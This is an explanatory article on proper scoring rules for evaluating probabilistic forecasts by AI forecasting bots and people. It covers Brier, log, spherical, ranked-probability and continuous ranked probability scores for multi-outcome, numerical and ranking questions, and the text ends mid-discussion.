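# Scoring AI forecasters on multiple outcomes, numerical distributions and rankings

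## Forecast formats and what makes a score honest

Probabilistic forecasting means stating how likely future events are, in numbers that anyone can later compare with what happened. Weather services have done it for decades, and members of the public do it on Metaculus, a website for forecasts about politics, science and technology. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether large language models can do it too. They usually test a bot, which is a language model together with its prompts, research tools and the steps that combine several of its answers into one.

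Most of these tests use yes-or-no questions, but many useful forecasts have other formats. Each format needs its own scoring method, which must give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

### Four kinds of forecast

A forecasting question is a question about a future fact, with written rules for deciding the answer. Its resolution is both the moment when someone applies those rules and the answer they reach. The elicitation format is the form in which the organiser asks for the forecast.

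The simplest format is a yes-or-no question. One question in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark for language models (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent over the current month's figure by a set date. The forecaster gives one number, the probability of yes.

Other questions have several possible answers, of which exactly one will come true. Karger and colleagues also pair questions, such as whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will reach an all-time high and whether the United States will enter a recession. The pair can turn out in four ways, so the forecaster gives four probabilities, which should add up to 1. Two separate probabilities would not show that a recession makes a stock market record less likely.

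When the answer is a number, the full forecast is a distribution, which gives a probability for every range of values. For example, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared methods for forecasting the average wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Forecasters often submit a summary of the distribution, such as a list of percentiles, an interval that should contain the outcome nine times in ten, or a single best guess.

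The last format is a ranking, such as the order in which the twenty clubs of the Premier League, England's top football division, will finish the season. A forecaster can submit a single order, or she can state the probability that each club finishes in each place, which gives a table of 400 numbers called a rank-probability matrix.

### Scores that reward exaggeration

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The forecaster does not know the outcome when she answers, so she cares about her expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome. For a yes-or-no question, if she believes that yes has probability q and reports r, which need not equal q, her expected score is q times the score of r after a yes, plus 1 − q times the score of r after a no.

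The obvious rule is to award a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates a problem with this rule by asking whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six, when the forecaster knows that the probability is one in six. The table gives her expected score for four possible reports under this rule and two others, the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better.

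| Report | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.833 | 0.167 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.800 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 16.7% (honest) | 0.722 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.633 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Under the obvious rule, the forecaster does best by declaring a six impossible. For any event, if the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected score is (1 − q) + r(2q − 1). This is a straight line in r, so the best report always lies at one end. A forecaster who believes 49 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 0, and one who believes 51 percent by reporting 100. Under the Brier and log scores, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

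A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. Plain accuracy, which gives a point when the outcome rated most likely happens, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an outcome is 51 percent likely expects the same score from reporting 99 percent.

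Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who exaggerates lowers her expected score. Metaculus calculates by how much for a rescaled log score and a forecaster who believes an event is 80 percent likely. She can expect 28 points if she reports 80 percent, 24 if she reports 70, 21 if she reports 90 and −34 if she reports 99. Yet the report of 99 scores highest of the four whenever the event happens, which she believes it will on four such questions out of five. One question is therefore very weak evidence about a forecaster, and the incentive to be honest comes from average scores over many questions.

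### Where proper scores come from

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was in 1950 the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated the requirement in its modern form in 1956. He and later Leonard Savage found that all such scores have a common structure, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved the result for forecasts of nearly any kind. Frongillo (2022), in *Quantum Information Elicitation*, writes it compactly. With r for the report and y for the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, every proper score for which higher is better has the form

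S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r) · (y − r)

where G is a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downward, and G′ is its slope. Any convex G gives a proper score, and a G without straight stretches gives a strictly proper one. With more than two outcomes, r and y become lists with one entry per outcome and the formula stays the same.

This works because choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent to the curve G. For a fixed report r, the expected score as a function of the belief q is the straight line G(r) + G′(r)(q − r), which is tangent to G at r. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the highest tangent at the belief q is the one that touches the curve there, and the forecaster picks it by reporting q. Conversely, under any proper score, the honest forecaster's expected score at each belief is the highest value among a family of straight lines, so it is a convex function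 of her belief. The rule that failed on the die also gives a straight line for each report, but these lines all cross at a belief of one half, so the highest line is always the one for a report of 0 or 100 percent.

For the Brier score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, G(r) is −r(1 − r). For the log score it is r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The vertical gap at q between the curve and its tangent at r is the score that a forecaster who believes q loses on average by reporting r. Under the Brier score that gap is (q − r)², so an error of four percentage points loses the same amount anywhere on the scale. The log score's curve bends more sharply towards 0 and 1, so the same error loses more there. Under the log score, someone who believes 4.1 percent and reports 0.1 percent loses about 35 times as much as someone who believes 54 percent and reports 50.

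Properness ensures only that forecasters can't expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Two proper scores can still rank two flawed forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Sharp forecasts lie near 0 or 100 percent for yes-or-no questions and have narrow intervals for numerical ones.

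Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated forecasters of this sort for a numerical quantity. On each of 10,000 days, a computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. The ideal forecaster saw the state and used it. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the long-run distribution every day. The ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals contained the outcome on 90.0 percent of days, and the climatological forecaster's on 90.7 percent. Statisticians call this share coverage, and it was nearly the same for both. But the ideal forecaster's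 intervals were narrower, averaging 3.29 units wide against 4.65, and its average log score was better, at −1.41 against −1.75.

The simulation also included an "unfocused" forecaster, who blended the right distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. His coverage was 90.1 percent, as good as anyone's, although all his forecasts were distorted. The distortion showed up in his log score of −1.53. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. Without that condition, sharpness is as easy to achieve as calibration, since anyone can claim to be certain.

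A proper score rewards both qualities, which makes it a good basis for ranking forecasters but a poor way to diagnose their weaknesses. Suppose that in the rainy town the chance of rain is 10 percent on half the days and 50 percent on the other half. Anna says 30 percent every day. Ben can tell the two kinds of day apart, but he overstates the chance of rain by 20 points, so he says 30 percent on the drier days and 70 percent on the wetter ones. Both have an average Brier score of 0.21.

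Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that separates differences hidden in the average score. An expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and among calibrated forecasters it goes together with sharpness. Anna has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. Ben has 0.04 of each, and they cancel. Ben's fault is much easier to fix, because subtracting 20 points from all his forecasts lowers his score to 0.17, while no such correction helps Anna.

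The remaining 0.21 is the uncertainty term, 0.3 × 0.7, which depends on the town's weather and not on the forecaster. A forecaster with no skill would get a far lower Brier score in a desert. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

### What counts as an honest single number

Organisers often ask for one number instead of a distribution, which makes it ambiguous what an honest answer is. For example, a forecaster might think a product has a 60 percent chance of shipping on time and a 40 percent chance of shipping ten months late. The mean of her forecast is a four-month delay and the median is no delay, and both are honest summaries of her belief. Her best answer is four months if the organiser scores her by squared error, and zero if he uses absolute error.

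Similarly, a score can elicit a forecaster's 90th percentile by penalizing each unit of error nine times as heavily when the outcome is above her stated number as when it is below. She improves her expected score by raising her number until she sees only a 10 percent chance that the outcome will exceed it.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that an uninformed forecaster can score better than an informed one when nobody specifies which quantity to forecast, such as the mean or the median. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew the process submitted the true mean for each day, while a pessimist submitted 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). Under absolute percentage error, the most common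 measure among businesses in three of the four surveys Gneiting lists, the pessimist's average error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's.

The statistician lost because she submitted means, while the median minimises expected absolute error. The distribution was lopsided, with a median less than half its mean, and her absolute error fell to 0.86 once she submitted medians. Gneiting recommends that the organiser either announce the score beforehand or ask for a named feature, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, and use a score that fits it.

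For some features of a forecast, no score makes the honest report the best one. The standard example is variance, the usual measure of spread. A person who is certain that the answer is 0 has a variance of zero, and so does a person who is certain that it is 10. If zero were the best report for both of them, it would also be the best report for someone who gives each answer a 50 percent chance, because her expected score is the average of theirs. But her variance is 25. An organiser who asks a bot only for its variance therefore cannot ensure that the honest answer gets the best expected score. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) explains that the organiser can still get the variance indirectly, by eliciting the mean of the quantity and the mean of its square.

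### Why benchmarks began with yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no questions avoid most of these problems, since the probability of yes fully describes the forecaster's belief. They are also easy to produce in bulk. Karger and colleagues generate questions by filling in fixed templates from public datasets on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia, and take others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Their first question bank held 6,435 questions. A program looks up the answers every night, and no judge has to decide whether a forecast was close enough. For market questions that are still open, the program provisionally scores a model against the crowd's probability from the day before.

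Brier scores on yes-or-no questions are also easy to compare across subjects. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25, whether the questions are about protests in Niger or the price of a share. By contrast, there is no natural way to average an error of 40 protests with an error of 40 dollars, because the units differ.

A question about whether protests will rise by at least 10 percent reveals only one point of the forecaster's distribution. A model that predicts a tripling and one that predicts a 12 percent rise may both assign a 95 percent probability to that outcome, and so get the same score.

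## Scoring probabilities over several outcomes

When a forecaster gives a probability to each of several possible answers, the organiser has to decide whether the probabilities on the wrong answers should affect the score, and whether it matters how close those answers were to the right one.

### Four scores and one example

The multi-outcome Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, with the option that happened coded as 1 and the others as 0. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. On a yes-or-no question it counts the error for both yes and no, so a 50 percent guess gets 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25. The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The spherical score divides that probability by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities in the forecast, and higher is better.

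The ranked probability score (RPS) is used for questions whose options have a natural order, such as whether a central bank will cut, hold or raise its interest rate. It applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities. At each boundary between adjacent options, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome falls below the boundary, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The RPS is the sum of these squares. In the central bank example, the two boundaries correspond to the questions "will it cut?" and "will it cut or hold?".

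Suppose the bank cuts, and three forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecast (cut, hold, raise) | Brier (lower is better) | RPS (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| B: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| C: 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.454 | 0.378 | −0.799 | 0.757 |

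The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. A and B both gave 50 percent to a cut, so they tie. C gave it 45 percent and comes last.

Under the Brier and spherical scores, C comes first, although it gave the actual outcome less probability than the other forecasters did. The Brier score can also be written as 1 − 2p + (the sum of all the squared probabilities), where p is the probability of what happened. Without the last term, this would be the rule from the die example, which rewards exaggeration. The last term penalizes concentrating probability on few options, and it is the same whatever happens. It is 0.5 for A and 0.354 for C. That difference of 0.146 outweighs the 0.1 added to C's score because it gave the cut 5 points less probability than A did. If the bank had held its rate, A would have scored 0.5 and C 0.804.

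Of the four scores, only the RPS separates A from B, because it is sensitive to distance. A put its other 50 percent on a hold, which is next to a cut, while B put it on a raise, at the far end. Many authors divide the RPS by the number of boundaries, which turns 0.25 and 0.5 into 0.125 and 0.25 without changing the order. With two options there is only one boundary, and the RPS is the ordinary Brier score, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) shows for matches between video-game teams. As the categories become ever narrower, the RPS turns into the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for numerical forecasts.

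All four scores are strictly proper, but they treat mistakes differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that the log score penalizes errors towards uncertainty less than errors towards confidence, while the spherical score does the opposite. If the true chances of three options are 60, 20 and 20 percent, a bold forecaster might say 70, 15 and 15, and a timid one 50, 25 and 25. Both lose the same expected Brier score compared with forecasting the true chances. The timid forecaster loses less under the log score (0.020 against 0.023), and the bold one loses less under the spherical score (0.007 against 0.010).

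The meaning of a Brier score also depends on the number of options. A forecaster who knows nothing and spreads her probability evenly over n options scores 1 − 1/n. The temperature markets in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) offer between 7 and 11 temperature ranges to bet on, so she would score between 0.857 and 0.909. A score of 0.8 would be slightly better than an even spread in those markets, but worse than the 0.667 an even spread gets on a question with three options.

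### Should football forecasts get credit for near misses?

Football researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether a score should consider the order of the results. Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argue in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* that it must. If the home team leads by one goal, one away goal makes the match a draw and a second makes it an away win, so a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In a lottery, by contrast, if the winning number is 10, a guess of 9 is no closer than a guess of 49. They found nine earlier studies that had used an explicit score for football forecasts, and none of those scores considered order.

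They tested six scoring rules on five invented matches, each with a result and two rival forecasts, one of which they consider clearly better. Only the ranked probability score (RPS) gave the better score to the forecast they preferred in all five. In the fourth match, the home team wins. One model gave a home win, a draw and an away win probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the other gave them 60, 10 and 30. The two models get the same Brier score and the same log score, but the RPS, divided by two, is 0.085 for the first and 0.125 for the second, and lower is better.

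The fifth match is the most contentious. The home team wins again, and Constantinou and Fenton prefer a forecast of 50 percent for a home win, 45 for a draw and 5 for an away win to one of 55, 10 and 35, although the second gave the actual result more probability. They argue that the first forecast better serves a gambler who wants to bet that the home team will not lose, because it makes an away win unlikely.

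In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2021) objects to judging forecasts by a single result. Suppose a home win really had a 90 percent chance and a draw 10 percent. A forecaster who gave those probabilities was better than one who was certain of a home win, even if the home team won. Wheatcroft also argues that a gambler who wants to bet on whether the away team will win should score forecasts of that yes-or-no question directly.

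Both objections are right. The five matches show that the RPS agrees with Constantinou and Fenton's intuitions about single results, but not that using it identifies better forecasters. The RPS also looks less natural for football when its formula is simplified. With three options, and before any division, it equals the squared error on the home win plus the squared error on the away win, which is the Brier score without the draw term. It suits people who bet on or against either team, but anyone interested in draws has little reason to choose it.

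Wheatcroft himself prefers the log score. He argues that only the probability given to the actual result should count, because we learn little or nothing from a home win about how likely a draw or an away win was. A score with this property is called local, and the log score is the only proper local score when there are more than two outcomes. With two outcomes every score is local, because one probability fixes the other. He also points out that differences in average log score are easy to interpret. A forecaster who is ahead by one bit gave the actual results, on average, twice the probability her rival did.

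In Wheatcroft's first simulation, the computer picked one of two forecasts at random as the true chances for each match and drew a result from it. A perfect forecaster always issued the true forecast, and an imperfect forecaster always issued the other. Wheatcroft measured how often each score ranked the perfect forecaster first after a given number of matches. The log score did best overall. The RPS did much worse than the Brier and log scores when the first forecast gave a home win, draw and away win chances of 60, 25 and 15 percent, and the second gave them 60, 15 and 25 percent. A home win is equally likely under both, so it is no evidence for either, and the Brier and log scores rate both forecasts equally after one. The RPS favours the first forecast after every home win, which adds noise from 60 percent of the matches.

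In the second experiment, he turned bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches into probabilities. For each simulated match, he used one match's probabilities as the true chances and gave the imperfect forecaster a similar set from another match. When the two sets differed by less than 2.5 percentage points per result on average, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With larger errors, the log score usually still did best, and the other two did about equally well.

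The log score had an advantage in these tests, however. The forecaster with the higher total log score is the one whose forecasts gave the actual results a higher probability. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each was equally likely beforehand to be that one, no other method picks correctly more often, apart from ties. Real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, and proper scores can then rank them differently. Wheatcroft leaves that case to future work.

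Researchers still use both the RPS and the log score. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italy's top division, uses the RPS as its main score, while *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites Wheatcroft's objection and reports the log score as well. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), a review, recommends choosing a score that fits the purpose of the forecast. On that advice, the log score is the better default for football results, because a bet on a home win loses whether the match ends in a draw or an away win. The RPS makes more sense for temperature, where a forecast that is one range off is still useful for deciding what to wear.

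### Answers that leave most options out

Few forecasters will give a probability for each of several hundred options. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023) shows how to score a forecast that lists only the few most likely options. The organiser divides the leftover probability equally among the unlisted options and then scores the completed forecast as usual.

Suppose five options have true chances of 50, 44, 3, 2 and 1 percent. If a forecaster gives the true chances for only the first two, the organiser splits the remaining 6 percent equally among the other three. Her expected Brier score is then 0.5552, compared with 0.5550 for a complete forecast. If she lists only the first option, at 50 percent, her expected score is 0.688, and if she gives it 100 percent, her expected score is 1.

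The log score works less well with such lists. When the true chances are 99, 1, 0, 0 and 0 percent, a forecaster who lists only the first option scores 0.4 percent worse than a complete forecast under the Brier score and 25 percent worse under the log score. Dividing the remaining 1 percent equally among the four unlisted options gives the second option 0.25 percent instead of 1 percent. The difference is small but the ratio is large, and the log score depends on ratios. Resin therefore recommends the Brier version for comparing lists of different lengths.

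With one extra rule, the score rewards a forecaster for listing the options she thinks most likely, with her honest probability for each. Without that rule, she could sometimes score better by listing a less likely option. Suppose the chances are 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent, and the organiser wants two options. An honest list gives 50 and 20, and dividing the remaining 30 percent equally puts 15 on each unlisted option. Listing the 50 and the 10 instead leaves 40 percent, or 20 for each unlisted option, which matches the true chances exactly and would beat the honest list. Resin prevents this by treating a list as invalid if an unlisted option ends up with more probability than a listed one. The organiser then scores only the part of the list that passes this test and adds a penalty.

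### Free-text answers

Some questions don't list possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write about 52,000 such questions from news articles, forming the OpenForesight collection. A sample question written by the same method asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is right, and another language model judges whether it matches the true answer. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Higher scores are better.

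If the forecaster believes her answer has probability p and she states probability q, her expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest, at p², when q equals p. She therefore does best by naming the answer she finds most likely and stating the probability she believes it has. If she thinks one candidate is 60 percent likely, she can expect 0.36 from naming him, compared with 0.09 from naming a candidate she thinks is 30 percent likely. Her expected score is the same whether she believes the remaining 40 percent belongs to one rival or is spread over fifty.

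Chandak and colleagues derive this formula from the multi-outcome Brier score by assuming that the forecaster gives every other answer a probability of zero, which they admit in a footnote is not strictly correct. The assumption is harmless because Resin's method gives the same formula, apart from a constant and the sign, for a list of one answer when the number of possible answers grows without limit. Each unlisted answer's share of the probability then shrinks to zero.

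A similar-looking formula lacks this property. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, scores multiple-choice answers by the confidence c in the chosen option: (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong, with lower being better. This is the Brier score for the question "is my choice right?", and a forecaster can make that question easier by choosing an unlikely option. Suppose she gives four options probabilities of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent. If she chooses the first and honestly reports 50 percent confidence, her expected score is 0.25. If she instead chooses one of the 10 percent options and claims 26 percent confidence, just enough to make it look like her favourite, her expected score is 0.116. The OpenForesight score is this score with the sign flipped and one point added for a right answer. The added point gives the forecaster a reason to choose the most likely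 answer.

A proper score can be a poor training signal. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on their score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples. A guess with an honest confidence of 10 percent has an expected score of only 0.01, so the model gained little by guessing. They then added a point for each right answer, which raises that expected score to 0.11. The best stated confidence q is still the probability p that the answer is right, because the bonus does not depend on q. With the bonus, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

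### Splitting a question into yes-or-no questions

Many organisers avoid multi-outcome scores by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this conversion as relatively easy for most formats. Prophet Arena, the benchmark presented in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For example, the question of who will win the American basketball championship becomes one yes-or-no market per team. The data set has 1,367 events and 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. The score for an event is the average squared error over its markets.

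Splitting a question into one market per option is the natural format when several options can come true, such as which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025. When only one option can come true, forecasters still do best by answering honestly, because each market has its own proper score. If the probabilities add up to 1, the squared errors add up to the multi-outcome Brier score, though their average can be very different from that sum.

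In a championship with thirty teams, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each team a one-in-thirty chance has a multi-outcome Brier score of 0.967. Averaged over the thirty markets, this becomes 0.032, which looks excellent beside the 0.25 for a 50 percent guess on a single yes-or-no question. The average is low because twenty-nine of the thirty answers are "no", and almost anyone gets those nearly right. Even a forecaster who is certain of the wrong team averages only 0.067.

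As a result, the championship hardly affects a model's average over events. A perfect forecast would score only 0.032 better than an uninformed one on the championship, compared with 0.25 better on an even yes-or-no question. If the organiser averages over all markets, the championship counts thirty times and pulls every model's score towards zero. A reference forecast helps in both cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which covers 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares models with a forecast based on how often the answer was yes. Yang and colleagues use market prices as the reference.

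Splitting a forecast into yes-or-no questions also changes the log score. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) averages three yes-or-no log losses per match, one each for the home win, the draw and the away win. This average is not local, meaning that it also depends on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. After a home win, a forecast of 50, 25 and 25 percent gets a better score than one of 50, 50 and 0, while their ordinary log scores are equal.

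A forecaster who answers each question separately may also give probabilities that do not add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models to classify 160 texts, a different task from forecasting but with the same structure. Each text had exactly one of three labels, and the models gave a separate probability for each. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, added up to 1.14 on average. Those from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights, added up to 0.71 when the researchers read them from the probabilities it assigned to its first word. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) turns this inconsistency into a test that needs no outcomes, based on the profit a trader could guarantee. Someone who sold a bet paying $1 on each label, priced at Jev's average probabilities, would collect $1.14 and pay out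 $1.

The usual correction is rescaling, or dividing each probability by the total. The Polymarket weather study rescales market prices before scoring them. The multi-outcome log score needs some correction, because otherwise a forecaster could get a perfect score by giving every option 100 percent. But rescaling does not recover the probabilities a model would give if asked about all the options together. Li and colleagues asked Jev about the labels both separately and in one multiple-choice question. Its probability for a label differed between the two formats by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after rescaling.

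Dividing the probabilities by their total doesn't always improve the Brier score either. Suppose the separate probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.24, which add up to 1.14, and the first option happens. The squared errors add up to 0.468 before rescaling and 0.483 after it. Subtracting a third of the excess from each probability instead gives 0.461, and the reduction of 0.0065 is the same whichever option happens. When many probabilities are very small, the organiser has to stop subtracting at zero and take the rest of the excess from the larger ones.

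When the options are ordered, such as temperature ranges, the organiser can also choose how to split the forecast into yes/no questions. If each question covers one range, the squared errors add up to the Brier score. If each question covers one threshold, such as whether the temperature will be at most 20 degrees, they add up to the ranked probability score (RPS), which gives some credit for probability placed on ranges near the correct one.

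## Scoring a full distribution for a number

As with scores for ordered options, some scores for numerical forecasts give credit for probability placed near the outcome and others don't, so the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher.

Suppose two forecasters predict how many percentage points a country's inflation rate will change by over the next year, and the answer turns out to be 0. Forecaster A expected a rise. Her forecast was a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about 95 percent of the probability between 0 and 2. Forecaster B had no idea which way inflation would go. His curve had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so his 95 percent range ran from about −7 to 7.

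### The log score

On a smooth curve, any exact value has a probability of zero. The log score therefore uses the probability density, which is the height of the curve at the outcome y:

log score = ln p(y)

A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly between 0 and 4 has a density of 0.25 everywhere in that range. At 0, A's density is 0.108 and B's is 0.114. Their log scores for an outcome of 0 are −2.23 and −2.17, so B scores slightly higher.

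Densities depend on the units. If the question had asked for hundredths of a percentage point, both curves would be 100 times lower and both log scores would fall by 4.6, but B's lead would stay the same. The lead also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the answer, such as taking its logarithm, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*.

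The log score needs the whole density, which causes several problems. A forecaster who gave the outcome a density of zero scores minus infinity, and so does her average over any set of questions that includes it, which is why Metaculus adds a small minimum density to every forecast. Some forecasts have no density at all, such as a rainfall forecast that gives a 60 percent chance to exactly zero. And if the answer is always a round number, a forecaster can raise her score without limit by putting ever thinner, taller spikes on the round numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem occurred in a machine-learning contest in 2005. Metaculus avoids it by using probabilities instead of densities when the possible answers are discrete. When an outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end of the range, as if she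 had answered a yes-or-no question.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the ranked probability score from a few ordered categories to every possible threshold. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the answer will be at most x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y was at most x and 0 otherwise. Each value of x poses the yes-or-no question "will the answer be at most x?", the squared term is the Brier score for that question, and the integral adds up the scores. The result has the same units as the answer, and lower is better.

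Suppose a forecaster gives a product a 50 percent chance of shipping in 10 weeks and a 50 percent chance of shipping in 20, and it ships in 10. For every threshold between 10 and 20 weeks, she gave a 50 percent chance that the product would ship by then, and it did, so her Brier score is 0.25. For all other thresholds she was certain and right, for a score of 0. Her CRPS is 0.25 times 10 weeks, or 2.5 weeks.

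An equivalent formula uses distances instead of thresholds:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average. In the shipping example, a draw misses the outcome by 5 weeks on average, and two draws also differ by 5 weeks on average, so the CRPS is again 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. With the first term alone, a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on her median. The second term counters this by reducing the penalty for spread-out forecasts. With both terms, the score is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite mean.

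The distance formula also lets an organiser ask a bot the same question a hundred times and score the sample of answers directly, without fitting a curve to it. If all the answers are the same, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology.

The CRPS also decomposes into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. In the simulated weather described earlier, the ideal forecaster, who knew the state of the atmosphere each day, has an expected CRPS of 0.564. The climatological forecaster, who issued the long-run distribution every day, has an expected CRPS of 0.798. Both are calibrated, so their miscalibration is zero. The uncertainty term is 0.798, and the ideal forecaster's discrimination is the difference between the two scores, 0.234.

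### Why the two scores disagree about A and B

A has a CRPS of 0.73 and B has 0.82, so A wins. In the distance formula, a draw from A's forecast misses the outcome by 1.01 on average, and her credit for spread is 0.28. A draw from B's forecast misses by 2.79, and his credit is 1.97. B gave 57 percent of his probability to changes of more than 2 points in either direction, while A gave them 2 percent. The log score depends only on the heights of the two curves at 0, where B's is about 6 percent higher.

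If two bell curves are equally wide, both scores always rate the one centred closer to the outcome as better. Disagreements like this one come from differences in width, because the log score penalises overconfidence more than vagueness and the CRPS does the reverse. Suppose a forecaster's honest standard deviation is 1. Under the log score, reporting 0.5 worsens her average score by 0.81, while reporting 2 worsens it by only 0.32. Under the CRPS, reporting 0.5 worsens it by 0.046 and reporting 2 by 0.092.

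Gneiting and Raftery saw the effect in real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. They had 16,015 cases, each with five runs of a weather model, and turned each set of runs into a bell curve. The runs agreed too closely, with actual errors 1.55 times as large as their spread suggested. So they multiplied the spread by a factor, chosen to give the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. They attribute the higher figure to some cases in which the five runs nearly coincided, which the log score penalizes very heavily unless the factor is large. They also tried scoring by the density itself, without the logarithm, which is the rule from the die example. That gave a best factor of 0.05, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

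Which score is better to use depends on what the forecast is for. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, imagine two forecasts of how many hospital beds patients will need. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and the actual number is 190. The log score rates the first forecast higher, because its longer tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. A score close to the CRPS, where lower is better, gives the first 103.9 and the second 87.8. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful, although both were bad. They add that the log score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

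### Why Metaculus kept a local score

Metaculus has always scored numerical questions with the log score, which is local. When it revised its scoring system, it considered switching to a score that takes the whole distribution into account, and explained its decision in an essay for users. The argument for switching was that such a score would favor forecasts nearer the outcome. Many users who answered its survey found it counterintuitive that local scores do not reward closeness.

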